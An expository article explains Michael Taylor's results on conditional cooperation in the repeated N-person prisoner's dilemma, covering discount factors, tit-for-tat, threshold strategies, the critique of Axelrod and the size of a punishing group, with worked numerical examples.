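# Conditional cooperation in the repeated N-person prisoner's dilemma: Taylor's results and the discount factor

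## The N-person prisoner's dilemma, its repetition and the discount factor

The N-person prisoner's dilemma comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Each of N people either cooperates, for example by helping to pay for something that benefits everyone, or defects, leaving the cost to the others. Each does better by defecting whatever the rest do, yet all of them prefer everyone cooperating to no one cooperating. If the same people face this choice repeatedly, they can make their cooperation depend on how the others behaved earlier, and defecting may no longer be the better choice. The political theorist Michael Taylor worked out when that happens, first in *Anarchy and Cooperation* (1976) and then, with many changes, in *The Possibility of Cooperation* (1987). His answer depends on the discount factor, a number that measures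 how much the players care about later rounds compared with the present one.

The two-person version came first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story. A prosecutor separates two accomplices and offers to free either one who confesses while the other stays silent. Each is better off confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. Taylor thought that few real problems outside international relations have only two players, so he gave most weight to the N-person case.

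### The stage game

A public good is one that any member of the public can enjoy, whether or not they helped provide it. Domestic peace and an unpolluted lake are examples. Someone who enjoys the good without contributing is a free rider.

Suppose that N players choose at the same time whether to contribute. Taylor assumes that a player's payoff depends only on the player's own choice and on how many of the others cooperate. It makes no difference who those others are. Two functions then describe the whole game. Let f(v) be the payoff to a player who cooperates when v others cooperate, and g(v) the payoff to a player who defects when v others cooperate. The functions are the same for everybody, and Taylor puts three conditions on them:

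1. g(v) > f(v) for every v from 0 to N − 1. Defecting pays more than cooperating, however many others cooperate.
2. f(N − 1) > g(0). Everyone prefers universal cooperation to universal defection.
3. g(v) > g(0) for every v above 0. A defector is better off when some of the others cooperate than when none do.

The first two conditions make the game a prisoner's dilemma. With two players they give the familiar ranking g(1) > f(1) > g(0) > f(0): defecting alone is best, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating alone. They also imply the third condition when all the other players cooperate, since g(N − 1) > f(N − 1) > g(0). The third condition adds that a defector who benefits from a smaller number of cooperators loses something if they all stop, which matters when only part of the group cooperates. Taylor remarks that in practice both functions usually rise with every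 additional cooperator. Thomas Schelling's narrower definition of the game, from 1973, requires this.

An example from Russell Hardin (not Garrett Hardin, who wrote "The tragedy of the commons") makes the conditions concrete. A contribution costs the contributor 1 and produces benefits worth r in total. All N players share those benefits equally, so each of them, the contributor included, receives r/N. The two payoff functions are then

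f(v) = r(v + 1)/N − 1

g(v) = rv/N

Subtracting f(v) from g(v) gives 1 − r/N, the net loss from contributing, which is the same however many others contribute. The first condition holds when this loss is positive, that is, when r < N. Each player gets r − 1 if everyone contributes and 0 if nobody does, so the second condition requires r > 1. The third then holds as well. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma exactly when 1 < r < N. If r > N, a contributor gets back more than they put in even when nobody else contributes, so there is no dilemma. If r < 1, the group as a whole gets back less than the contributor puts in, so cooperation isn't worthwhile.

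In one of Taylor's illustrations N = 100 and r = 5, so that a player who pays 1 gets back 0.05:

| Others who cooperate | Payoff from cooperating, f(v) | Payoff from defecting, g(v) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.95 | 0 |
| 19 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 99 | 4 | 4.95 |

In the middle row, twenty contributors just break even. Schofield (1985) draws attention to this number, which is N/r in general, in *Anarchy, Altruism and Cooperation*, a review of several books on the subject. Any group larger than N/r does better if all its members contribute than if none do, but each member would do better still by leaving the group while the others continue to contribute. Schofield also lets players contribute any fraction of a unit, but the best contribution is still zero because players get back only r/N of whatever they contribute.

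### The argument Taylor wanted to answer

If the players meet only once, then, they all defect. Taylor fully accepts this but disputes a political conclusion that people draw from it, which he traces to Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes held that people without a government would all prefer peace to the war of all against all, but that no individual would have a reason to hold back. Promising to hold back would not help much, because without an enforcer they would have no more reason to keep the promise than they had to hold back before making it. Hobbes concluded that they need a sovereign who can make them keep the peace.

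According to Taylor, most economists who write about public goods accept the core of this reasoning, as do environmentalists who think only strong state action can stop pollution and overfishing. In the book's introduction, Taylor gives whaling as a sad example. Seventeen countries set up the International Whaling Commission after the Second World War and gave it no powers of enforcement. Its members often could not agree on the quotas that biologists recommended, and when they did agree on limits, some countries ignored them.

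Set out in steps, the argument for the state runs as follows:

1. Where public goods are at stake, people's preferences at any one time are those of a prisoner's dilemma, at least in large groups.
2. People in that position will not cooperate voluntarily.
3. Their failure to cooperate makes the state desirable.

Taylor objects to all three steps. Against the first, he argues that many public goods create games other than the prisoner's dilemma. For example, two farmers may depend on a dyke that either could maintain alone. They are playing Chicken if each would rather the other did the work, but would do it alone rather than let the dyke fail. Two people who share a vegetable patch are playing an Assurance game if they can control the weeds together but not alone, so that each wants to weed if the other does. Against the third step, Taylor points out that the state may change people's preferences,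 perhaps by making them less willing to help one another, in which case those preferences cannot serve as a fixed standard for judging the state.

Taylor uses his results on repeated play to challenge the second step. He accepts the first in full, which he calls assuming the worst. He argues that most choices about public goods recur. Whaling fleets decide every year how many whales to take, a factory decides continually whether to treat its waste, and people must keep choosing whether to refrain from robbery and violence. Conclusions about a game played once may not apply to these repeated choices.

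Scholars have debated whether Hobbes reasoned in terms of a prisoner's dilemma. Eggers, in *Hobbes and game theory revisited*, traces the debate to a 1969 study by David Gauthier, and McLean (1981), in *The Social Contract in Leviathan and the Prisoner's Dilemma Supergame*, asked whether repetition would lead Hobbes's people to keep an agreement to obey a sovereign. Taylor reads Hobbes more generously than the three steps suggest. Hobbes wrote that a man should be willing to give up his right to all things "when others are so too", which looks much like conditional cooperation. On this reading, the sovereign is there mainly to assure people who would cooperate anyway that others will too. But Hobbes did not explicitly include time in his argument or consider how the value people put on later benefits affects their willingness to cooperate now.

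A successful argument against the second step would show only that voluntary cooperation among self-interested people is possible under stated conditions, not that those conditions are common. Taylor says plainly that he is not offering a positive theory of anarchy.

The two books pursue this aim differently. Taylor wrote the first in 1973–74, when there was little theory of the repeated game, especially with many players. In the second, he left only the chapter on Hobbes and Hume unchanged. He rewrote the central chapter almost completely, with much less algebra, and split it into one chapter on two players and one on N. For two players, he showed that conditions he had earlier proved only necessary for an equilibrium are also sufficient. To the N-person chapter he added a section answering several readers' criticism that, if part of the group can sustain cooperation without the rest, every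 player would rather be among the rest, and the theory does not determine who cooperates and who does not. In the final chapter, on anarchy, he makes his claims less confidently than before.

In the preface to the second book, Taylor also said that he would not review the economists' growing theory of repeated games, much of which dealt with a fixed number of rounds or left out discounting. He dismissed laboratory experiments because he thought they were too short for discounting to have any effect and paid too little to bring out rational behaviour.

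### Repetition and discounting

The stage game, which Taylor calls the constituent game, is the single game that the players repeat, and the supergame is the whole sequence of repetitions. In every round the players choose simultaneously, knowing what everyone did in all earlier rounds. The payoff functions and the set of players stay the same throughout. The players may talk and make promises, but nothing forces them to keep their promises. A strategy for the supergame specifies what a player does in the first round and in every later round, for each possible history of earlier choices.

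To compare two plans, a player has to compare two endless streams of payoffs, and discounting makes this possible. The discount factor, δ, is what a payoff of 1 is worth now if it arrives one round later, and it lies between 0 and 1. Taylor writes it as *a* and calls 1 − δ the discount rate. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 100 is worth 90 now if it arrives one round later and 81 if it arrives two rounds later.

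Taylor's players receive their first payoff at the end of round 1, so a payoff of x in every round has the present value

S = δx + δ²x + δ³x + …

Multiplying both sides by δ gives the same series without its first term. Hence S − δS = δx, and

S = δx/(1 − δ)

With δ = 0.9, a payoff of x = 4 in every round is worth 36 in total. If the same stream starts one round later, its value is δ times as large, or δ²x/(1 − δ), which is 32.4. Schofield leaves the first round undiscounted, so his totals are larger by a factor of 1/δ. This factor is the same for every strategy, so it doesn't change which one is best.

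The discount factor δ can represent impatience, meaning that people care less about later payoffs, or the probability that there will be another round. If the game continues with probability 0.9 after each round, players with no impatience will count a payoff in the next round at nine tenths of its value, so δ = 0.9, and they can expect ten rounds on average. If both impatience and uncertainty about continuation are present, δ is the product of the two factors. For example, a discount factor of 0.95 for impatience and a continuation probability of 0.9 give δ = 0.855. The algebra is the same under either reading, but the difference matters in applications because a low δ may describe short-sighted people or patient people whose group is likely to break up soon.

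Taylor allows discount factors to differ between players but assumes that each player's factor stays constant over time. This assumption is restrictive but convenient. The game ahead looks the same from every round, so players do not have to redo their calculations as the game goes on.

If the players know which round is last, they defect in every round. Suppose they know that there will be exactly T rounds. In round T no one can respond later to a defection, so the players act as if they were playing the stage game once, and they defect. In round T − 1 they know that everyone will defect in round T whatever happens now, so they have no reason to cooperate and defect again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, however large T is.

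But Taylor notes work from 1982 by David Kreps and colleagues in which slight uncertainty about the other players' motives, options or payoffs is enough to block the argument. The argument also fails if the game has a fixed chance of ending in each round, because the players never know that a round is the last.

### What holds at every discount factor

Taylor uses Nash equilibrium to test whether a pattern of behaviour can last. A set of strategies, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player could get a larger payoff by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. If everyone expects such a pattern, nobody has a reason to depart from it. A Nash equilibrium can rely on threats that players would not carry out; subgame perfection, a stricter test, rules out such threats. When a game has several Nash equilibria, the concept also does not determine which one will occur. The stage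 game has only one, in which everybody defects.

Universal unconditional defection is still an equilibrium when the game is repeated, for any payoffs that satisfy the conditions and any value of δ. Suppose that every player defects in every round, no matter what has happened. If one player switches to another strategy, the others will not react. In any round where the new strategy leads the player to cooperate, the player gets f(0) instead of g(0), and f(0) is smaller than g(0) by the first condition. Payoffs in all other rounds stay the same. In the example with 100 players, each attempt to start cooperation lowers the player's payoff in that round by 0.95 and does not lead anyone else to cooperate.

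Universal unconditional cooperation is never an equilibrium. If all the others cooperate unconditionally, a player who switches to permanent defection gets g(N − 1) instead of f(N − 1) in every round. In the example, that is 4.95 instead of 4 per round, and with δ = 0.9 the discounted total is 44.55 instead of 36. Greater patience does not remove the incentive to defect, because the defector gains in every round and never suffers a later loss.

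If some players always cooperate and the rest always defect, any cooperator can again gain by switching to defection, since nobody responds. So any equilibrium with lasting cooperation needs some players who would stop cooperating if others stopped. Against such players, a defector gets a higher payoff for one round and then loses some or all of the benefit of the others' cooperation. The discount factor δ determines whether the immediate gain outweighs the later loss.

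## The lowest discount factor at which everyone can cooperate

With only two players, the simplest way to make cooperation conditional is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. If both players do this, they cooperate in every round. Taylor works out how patient they have to be for neither to gain by playing differently. Most of his reasoning also applies to larger groups, but one of the two conditions he finds disappears with three or more players.

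### Tit-for-tat between two players

Let y be the payoff from defecting alone, x from mutual cooperation, w from mutual defection and z from cooperating alone, so that y > x > w > z. In the N-player notation, these are g(1), f(1), g(0) and f(0). When both players use tit-for-tat, each receives x in every round, for a discounted total of δx/(1 − δ).

Suppose that one of them defects in every round instead. This brings y in round 1. The tit-for-tat player then defects too, and goes on defecting, so the payoff in every later round is w. Defecting doesn't pay if

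δx/(1 − δ) ≥ δy + δ²w/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ)/δ gives x ≥ (1 − δ)y + δw, and hence

δ ≥ (y − x)/(y − w)

A player can also exploit tit-for-tat more gently, by defecting in one round and cooperating in the next, over and over. The tit-for-tat player is always a round behind, so the payoffs run y, z, y, z and so on, with a total value of (δy + δ²z)/(1 − δ²). Steady cooperation is at least as good if x(1 + δ) ≥ y + δz, or

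δ ≥ (y − x)/(x − z)

A player who defects for one round gains y − x in that round but loses x − z in the next, when they cooperate alone to get the other player to cooperate again.

Taylor shows that no other strategy does better against tit-for-tat than the best of these three. A tit-for-tat player reacts only to the previous round, and the game ahead looks the same from every round, so the other player faces the same problem whenever the tit-for-tat player is about to cooperate. If cooperating is the best choice there, it will be the best choice in every later round, so the best reply is to cooperate throughout. If defecting is the best choice, the tit-for-tat player will respond by defecting in the next round. If the other player's best choice is then to cooperate, the original situation returns, and the best reply is to alternate between defecting and cooperating. If it is to defect again,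 the same choice recurs in the following round, and the best reply is to defect throughout. Mutual tit-for-tat is therefore an equilibrium exactly when each player's δ is at least as large as the larger of the two ratios.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 for y, x, w and z. With these, it takes a δ of (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5 to deter permanent defection and (5 − 3)/(3 − 0) ≈ 0.667 to deter alternation, so 0.667 is the critical discount factor. The present value of each way of playing against tit-for-tat changes with δ as follows:

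| δ | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate, defecting first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.00 | 2.27 | 2.38 |
| 0.6 | 4.50 | 3.90 | 4.69 |
| 0.7 | 7.00 | 5.13 | 6.86 |

At δ = 0.6, a player no longer gains by defecting permanently but still gains by alternating between defection and cooperation. Each defection gains the player 2 immediately and loses them 3 in the next round, a loss with a discounted value of only 1.8.

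Alternation is harder to deter than permanent defection when a player gains more by defecting against a cooperator (y − x) than by defecting against a defector (w − z). With Axelrod's payoffs these gains are 2 and 1. If a player who cooperated against a defector got −2 instead of 0, the δ needed to deter alternation would fall to 0.4, and the critical value would be 0.5, the δ needed to deter permanent defection. When the two gains are equal, so are the two ratios. *The role of decentralized punishment*, a textbook treatment published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, uses a game with equal gains, in which a cooperator gives up c so that the other player receives b. Both ratios are then c/b. If c is 1 and b is 2, a continuation probability of one half is enough, which gives an average of two rounds.

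The ratio for permanent defection is below 1 in every prisoner's dilemma, but the ratio for alternation can be 1 or more. It reaches 1 when 2x = y + z, which means that taking turns at defecting alone gives a player the same average payoff as mutual cooperation. Axelrod's definition of the game excludes such payoffs, but Taylor allows them because the players may then do well by taking turns, and he wants to know when they would.

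### Taylor's criticism of Axelrod

Axelrod ran two computer tournaments in which strategies for the repeated two-person game played one another in pairs. The first had fourteen entries and the second sixty-two. Game theorist Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit-for-tat, won both. Axelrod then asked when a population of tit-for-tat players would be safe from newcomers with other strategies. He calls a strategy collectively stable if no single newcomer can earn more against the established players than they earn against each other. His condition for tit-for-tat to be collectively stable uses the same two ratios.

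Taylor points out that Axelrod's proof that the condition is necessary follows the analysis in *Anarchy and Cooperation*, and he calls the proof that it is sufficient "incomplete (at least)". In 1976 Taylor himself had checked only permanent defection, alternation and one family of strategies with lengthening punishments. Axelrod notes that a tit-for-tat player can only be in one of two states, lists four repeating patterns of play against such a player, and rules out all but permanent defection and alternation as threats. He doesn't explain why the best reply has to repeat itself, and one of his sentences covers what follows a defection a second time when it should cover what follows a cooperative move. The missing step is that the other player faces the same problem each time the tit-for-tat player is about to make the same move. This step is short, and Axelrod's result is correct.

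Taylor's other objections are more fundamental. A collectively stable strategy is a best reply to itself, so the concept picks out only equilibria in which everyone uses the same strategy. It misses equilibria in which players use different strategies, and these turn out to be important in groups. A more serious problem is that the tournament consists of two-person games. In most public goods problems, people decide whether to contribute by looking at what the rest of the group does as a whole, and no collection of two-person games represents that. Even where people do deal with each other in pairs, Taylor, following Schofield's review, finds it strange to assume that they play an entire endless game with one partner, or with each partner in turn, when they might move around and meet different people at different times.

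Axelrod would not have disputed much of this. He says early on that he will look at only two players at a time, and in a note he refers readers to Taylor's 1976 book for a parallel treatment of the two-player and many-player cases. In another note he gives three reasons, taken from the psychologist Robyn Dawes, why larger groups are different: the harm from one defection is spread over many people, the defector may be anonymous, and no player has full control over what another receives. The third reason affects punishment. If one country breaks a whaling quota and another retaliates by catching more whales, every other country suffers too.

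### Requiring everyone else to cooperate

To extend tit-for-tat to a group, one has to decide how many defections should make a player defect, as FAO remarks. Taylor leaves this number open. A player who follows his strategy B_n cooperates in the first round. In each later round, the player cooperates if at least n other players cooperated in the previous round, and defects otherwise. The player needs to know only how many others cooperated, not which ones.

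The threshold n can be anything from 1 to N − 1. (With n = 0 the player would cooperate unconditionally.) If N = 2 and n = 1, B_n is ordinary tit-for-tat. Suppose first that all N players use the highest threshold, N − 1, so that each of them cooperates only if everyone else did. If nobody departs from this, they all cooperate for ever, and each receives f(N − 1) in every round. Now let one player defect in every round:

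1. In round 1 the other N − 1 players cooperate, so the defector receives g(N − 1).
2. Each of those others has seen only N − 2 others cooperate, one fewer than the threshold. All of them defect in round 2.
3. In round 2 nobody cooperates, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in round 3, and the same is true of every later round. The defector receives g(0) from round 2 onwards.

The defection therefore doesn't pay if

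δf(N − 1)/(1 − δ) ≥ δg(N − 1) + δ²g(0)/(1 − δ)

Multiplying by (1 − δ)/δ gives f(N − 1) ≥ (1 − δ)g(N − 1) + δg(0), and hence

δ ≥ [g(N − 1) − f(N − 1)]/[g(N − 1) − g(0)]

This is Taylor's condition (4.1). The numerator is the gain in the round of the defection. The denominator is that gain plus f(N − 1) − g(0), the amount the defector loses in each later round. The condition depends only on f(N − 1), g(N − 1) and g(0). The payoffs when half the group cooperates, for example, don't affect it, because a group with these thresholds never stays half cooperative.

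Since everyone prefers universal cooperation to universal defection, f(N − 1) is larger than g(0), and the fraction is smaller than 1. So in a prisoner's dilemma with any number of players, all of them can cooperate in equilibrium at some discount factor below 1. This is the core of Taylor's reply to the claim that people in a prisoner's dilemma will never cooperate voluntarily.

Every player must satisfy the condition. When discount factors differ, cooperation depends on the least patient player, because one player's defection ends everyone's cooperation in the next round, however patient the other N − 1 are.

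### Why alternation stops mattering

Condition (4.1) is the N-person version of the ratio for permanent defection. The ratio for alternation has no counterpart, and the reason lies in what players see after a defection. With two players, the punisher watches only the defector, who can restore cooperation by cooperating once. In a larger group the punishers also watch one another. The table shows what follows when a player opens with a defection and then plays tit-for-tat, or its equivalent for three players (C stands for cooperating and D for defecting):

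| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players: the one who deviates | D | C | D | C |
| Two players: the other | C | D | C | D |
| Three players: the one who deviates | D | C | D | D |
| Three players: each of the others | C | D | D | D |

In round 2 of the three-player game, both of the other players defect in response to the deviation in round 1. Both defect again in round 3, because each saw only one other player, the deviator, cooperate in round 2, and the threshold requires two. They would keep defecting even if the deviator cooperated in every round from then on.

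The last step in proving that condition (4.1) is sufficient is to rule out every other deviation. Any strategy that does better than B_n must defect at some point, and because the remaining game is the same from every round, Taylor can take that point to be round 1. With three or more players, the others then defect for ever whatever the deviator does. Cooperating against them in any later round earns f(0), which is less than the g(0) from defecting. The best deviation is therefore permanent defection, which condition (4.1) makes unprofitable.

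B_n with the highest threshold is therefore much harsher in a group than tit-for-tat is between two people, even though it looks like the same rule, because a single defection in the group ends cooperation permanently.

### Groups with more tolerant members

In Taylor's model, a group cannot sustain universal cooperation if all its members overlook a single defection. Suppose that every threshold is N − 2 or lower. If one player defects, each of the others still sees N − 2 cooperators and keeps cooperating. Defecting therefore pays at every discount factor, as it does against unconditional cooperators.

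A single strict member, with a threshold of N − 1, isn't enough either, because the others are tolerant and will keep cooperating if that member defects. At least two members must require everyone else's cooperation, so that any defection makes at least one other member stop cooperating.

Two players with strict thresholds may still be far too few to sustain cooperation. In the example with 100 players and r = 5, suppose that two players have a threshold of 99 and the rest would tolerate several defections. If one of the two defects, they lose only the other's contribution, worth 0.05 a round. The defector receives 4.95 in the first round and 4.90 in every later round, compared with 4 for cooperating. To deter defection, many more players have to stop cooperating, either at once or in a chain, as each player who stops brings the number of cooperators below someone else's threshold.

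Taylor describes how cooperation may partly collapse in one step and then stabilize, or unravel over several rounds. He concludes that such mixed groups can be in equilibrium if the players are patient enough, but he does not give general conditions because they depend on exactly how the thresholds are distributed.

A group of three is small enough to work out completely. Let the total benefit of a contribution be r = 2, so that everyone gets 1 if all three contribute, a lone defector gets 1.33, and each of two contributors gets 0.33 if the third defects. The critical discount factor depends on the thresholds as follows:

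| Thresholds of the three players | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 0.25 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 0.5 |
| 2, 1, 1 or 1, 1, 1 | none |

The value of 0.25 comes from condition (4.1). In a group with one tolerant member, suppose that one of the two strict players defects in round 1 and then cooperates in round 2. The other strict player defects in round 2, but the tolerant one still sees one cooperator and continues. In round 3 the other strict player, having seen two cooperators, cooperates again. The tolerant member therefore lets the group return to cooperation, but this also creates the problem of alternation. The deviator gains 0.33 in round 1 and loses 0.67 in round 2, when only two people contribute. The deviation is unprofitable only if δ is at least 0.5. Permanent defection is easier to deter in this group, requiring a δ of about 0.37.

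In this small group, replacing one strict member with a tolerant one doubles the minimum discount factor for cooperation, and replacing a second makes cooperation impossible. Tolerance makes cooperation harder here because nobody defects by accident or misjudges what the others did, so forgiveness can only help people who defect on purpose.

### The result in numbers

In the example with shared benefits, a lone defector gains g(N − 1) − f(N − 1) = (N − r)/N in the round of the defection. The denominator of condition (4.1) is g(N − 1) − g(0) = r(N − 1)/N. When all thresholds are N − 1, the critical discount factor is therefore

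δ = (N − r)/[r(N − 1)]

With N = 100 and r = 5, the lowest such discount factor is 95/495, or about 0.192. At δ = 0.2, just above that value, permanent cooperation is worth 4 × 0.2/0.8 = 1.00, slightly more than the 4.95 × 0.2 = 0.99 from permanent defection.

If δ is the probability of another round, a discount factor of 0.192 means that a hundred people can all cooperate even when they expect to play only about 1.24 rounds. The requirement is this low because one person's defection makes the 99 others stop contributing, so a defector gains 0.95 once and then loses 4 in every later round. If everyone lowered their threshold from 99 to 98, no discount factor would be high enough. The figure of 0.192 therefore applies to a group whose members all have a threshold of 99 and know that the others do.

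Raising r makes cooperation easier to sustain. With 100 players, the critical discount factor falls from 0.908 at r = 1.1 to 0.495 at r = 2 and 0.040 at r = 20. Taylor notes that if players hardly discount the future, conditional cooperation is worthwhile even when a contribution produces barely more than the amount contributed. If they care almost only about the present, r has to be close to N, so that a contributor gets back nearly the whole contribution in the same round.

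These figures also assume that players can respond in the next round. Taylor regards this as realistic for decisions such as whether to keep the peace, but not where people first have to train, buy equipment or build something. He expects such delays to make cooperation harder, since a defector can exploit the others for longer. If the response takes k rounds, the defector receives g(N − 1) in each of them, so δᵏ replaces δ in condition (4.1). In the example, the critical discount factor rises from 0.192 to 0.438 for a delay of two rounds, 0.719 for five and 0.848 for ten.

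### Why a harsher punishment would not help

No other threat the players might agree on, even one much more elaborate than B_n, would allow everyone to cooperate at a lower discount factor than condition (4.1) gives.

To see this, take any equilibrium in which all N players cooperate in every round, whatever they have threatened to do to a defector. Let one of them defect in every round. The others choose at the same time as the defector in round 1 and have had no warning, so they cooperate, and the defector receives g(N − 1). From round 2 onwards they may do whatever they like. But the defector's payoff depends only on how many of them cooperate, and a defector is worst off when none do. By continuing to defect, the player can be sure of at least g(0) in each round. Defecting is therefore worth at least

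δg(N − 1) + δ²g(0)/(1 − δ)

which is exactly what it is worth against players who use B_n with a threshold of N − 1. If δ is below the bound in condition (4.1), this is more than universal cooperation is worth, and the supposed equilibrium is not an equilibrium. Game theorists call g(0) the minimax payoff, the lowest level to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible. Condition (4.1) thus gives the critical discount factor for universal cooperation under any strategies at all, and B_n happens to achieve it.

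Axelrod makes this argument for two players, showing that a strategy that begins by cooperating can be collectively stable only if δ is at least (y − x)/(y − w), which is 0.5 with his payoffs. Tit-for-tat needs 0.667, so a harsher punishment can help when there are two players. Under grim trigger, a player cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. This prevents a defector from alternating between defection and cooperation against a cooperating opponent, and lowers the requirement to 0.5. With three or more players, grim trigger has no advantage over B_n with the highest threshold, which already denies a defector the others' cooperation permanently.

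The argument assumes that players can punish only by defecting. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989) studies groups that can expel a defector. There, the threat of expulsion can support cooperation even if the number of rounds is finite, and even if the remaining members would rather not shrink the group. Any penalty that leaves a defector with less than g(0) also lowers the bound. If the 99 others in the example could hold a defector to −1 per round instead of 0, the critical discount factor would drop from 0.192 to 0.95/5.95, or about 0.16. Taylor thought that groups of intermediate size, including most communities, need sanctions beyond defection itself to support conditional cooperation, but he saw no need for a central authority to impose them.

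## When only some cooperate: the size of the punishing group

If everyone's threshold is N − 1, a single player who always defects ends cooperation among all the others. But in the example with 100 players and r = 5, the other 99 would each receive 3.95 a round if they kept cooperating, almost as much as the 4 they would get if everybody contributed. Taylor therefore asks whether part of a group can go on cooperating while the rest always defect.

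Taylor divides the N players into three kinds. There are n_B conditional cooperators, who use the strategy B_n, and n_C unconditional cooperators. Everyone else defects unconditionally. The total number of cooperators is m = n_B + n_C.

### The threshold has to fit the number of cooperators

Suppose 30 of the 100 players are conditional cooperators with the same threshold, and the other 70 always defect. As long as all 30 contribute, each of them sees 29 others contributing. In general, if there are m conditional cooperators and all of them contribute, each sees m − 1 others contributing.

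If the threshold is 28 or lower, the others keep cooperating after one of the 30 defects, just as a whole group does when every threshold is below N − 1. The defector's payoff rises from f(29) = 0.50 to g(29) = 1.45 and stays there, so the player gains by defecting at every discount factor.

If the threshold is 30 or higher, cooperation ends after round 1 even though all 30 players follow the strategy. Each player sees only 29 others contribute in round 1, so each stops in round 2. A player who defects in round 1 gains 0.95 and loses nothing later, because the others would have stopped anyway.

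With a threshold of exactly 29, each conditional cooperator sees just enough others cooperating to continue, so a single defection leaves too few. The general rule is n = m − 1. Unconditional cooperators count towards the threshold, but players who always defect do not. Taylor calls this a tacit compact among the cooperators, who stop cooperating if one of them defects but tolerate the free riders outside the compact.

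The fit has to be exact, so the cooperators need to know how many of them there are and notice when one contribution out of 30 is missing. Bendor and Mookherjee (1987) also found, in *Institutional Structure and the Logic of Ongoing Collective Action*, that decentralized conditional cooperation can ease the repeated dilemma, provided all players perfectly monitor how individual choices affect the group's payoffs.

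### The condition on the discount factor

Let every conditional cooperator have the threshold m − 1, and let one of them switch to permanent defection:

1. In round 1 the other m − 1 cooperators still cooperate, so the defector receives g(m − 1).
2. The other n_B − 1 conditional cooperators have each seen only m − 2 others cooperate, and they defect from round 2 onwards.
3. The n_C unconditional cooperators continue, so the defector receives g(n_C) in every later round.

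The defection doesn't pay if

δf(m − 1)/(1 − δ) ≥ δg(m − 1) + δ²g(n_C)/(1 − δ)

Rearranging this in the same way as for condition (4.1) gives

δ ≥ [g(m − 1) − f(m − 1)]/[g(m − 1) − g(n_C)]

This is Taylor's condition (4.3). It becomes condition (4.1) when all N players are conditional cooperators, because then m = N and n_C = 0.

The other players must also have no reason to change their strategies. An unconditional cooperator who starts defecting provokes the same response but leaves one fewer unconditional cooperator, so they get g(n_C − 1) in later rounds. As long as g rises with the number of cooperators, this is less than g(n_C), so any discount factor that satisfies condition (4.3) also deters unconditional cooperators from defecting. Players who always defect have no reason to change, since nobody would respond if one of them cooperated.

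Condition (4.3) therefore applies only to the cooperators, and an agreement among some of the players can leave out the impatient ones. If 40 of the 100 players have a discount factor of 0.1, universal cooperation is impossible, because it requires every player to have a discount factor of at least 0.192. The other 60 can cooperate among themselves if each has a discount factor of at least 0.322.

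Taylor's claim that a conditional cooperator who deviates can do no better than defect permanently is true if there are at least three conditional cooperators. If there are only two, the deviator can cooperate again in round 2 and bring the other one back in round 3, as in two-person tit-for-tat, so the discount factor must also be high enough to deter alternation. In the example with shared benefits this makes no difference, because deterring either deviation requires the same discount factor.

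The ratio in condition (4.1), for universal cooperation, is always below 1, but the ratio in condition (4.3) is below 1 only if f(m − 1) is larger than g(n_C), meaning that a member does better inside the compact than by free riding on the unconditional cooperators alone. The definition of the prisoner's dilemma does not guarantee this.

### Why unconditional cooperators weaken the threat

If 50 members of a population of 100 cooperate, each cooperator receives 1.50 a round, whether all 50 are conditional or 25 are conditional and 25 contribute unconditionally. In either case, a conditional cooperator who defects gains 0.95 in the first round. If all 50 are conditional, the defector gets nothing afterwards and so loses 1.50 a round. If only 25 are conditional, the defector still receives 1.25 a round from the 25 unconditional contributors and so loses only 0.25. The critical discount factor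 is therefore 0.388 in the first case and 0.792 in the second.

The same problem can arise even if nobody always defects. Suppose that the N players consist only of conditional and unconditional cooperators, and that the conditional ones have the threshold N − 1. Everyone then cooperates, and the condition for this to be an equilibrium is

δ ≥ [g(N − 1) − f(N − 1)]/[g(N − 1) − g(n_C)]

Taylor numbers this (4.2). It replaces g(0) in condition (4.1) with g(n_C), which can determine whether any discount factor is high enough to deter defection. In the example, everyone receives 4 a round when all 100 contribute. With 79 unconditional cooperators, a conditional cooperator who defects will receive 3.95 a round after the other conditional cooperators have stopped. This loss of 0.05 a round offsets the initial gain of 0.95 only if the discount factor is at least 0.95. With 80 unconditional cooperators,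 the defector receives 4 a round afterwards, the same as before, and keeps the initial gain, so no discount factor below 1 is high enough.

### The punishing group in numbers

The players who matter for deterrence are the conditional cooperators who stop when one cooperator defects. They form the punishing group, and in the example with shared benefits its size is the only feature of the mixture that affects the critical discount factor. The three payoffs in condition (4.3) are

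f(m − 1) = rm/N − 1

g(m − 1) = r(m − 1)/N

g(n_C) = rn_C/N

The numerator is r(m − 1)/N − rm/N + 1, which equals (N − r)/N. The denominator is r(m − 1 − n_C)/N. Since m − n_C = n_B, this equals r(n_B − 1)/N. Dividing one by the other gives

δ ≥ (N − r)/[r(n_B − 1)]

The formula contains n_B − 1 because a member of the punishing group who defects loses the contributions of the other members. An unconditional cooperator who defects loses the contributions of all n_B members, so the corresponding bound has n_B instead.

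With N = 100 and r = 5, the formula reduces to 19/(n_B − 1). The last column of the table gives the payoff that each member of the group receives per round when nobody else contributes:

| Punishing group, n_B | Critical discount factor | Payoff per member and round |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 (out of reach) | 0 |
| 23 | 0.864 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 0.655 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.388 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 0.192 | 4.00 |

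The total number of cooperators no longer appears in the formula because each contribution in this example is worth the same 0.05 to everyone, however many contributions there are. The unconditional cooperators' contributions raise a player's payoff by the same amount before and after a defection.

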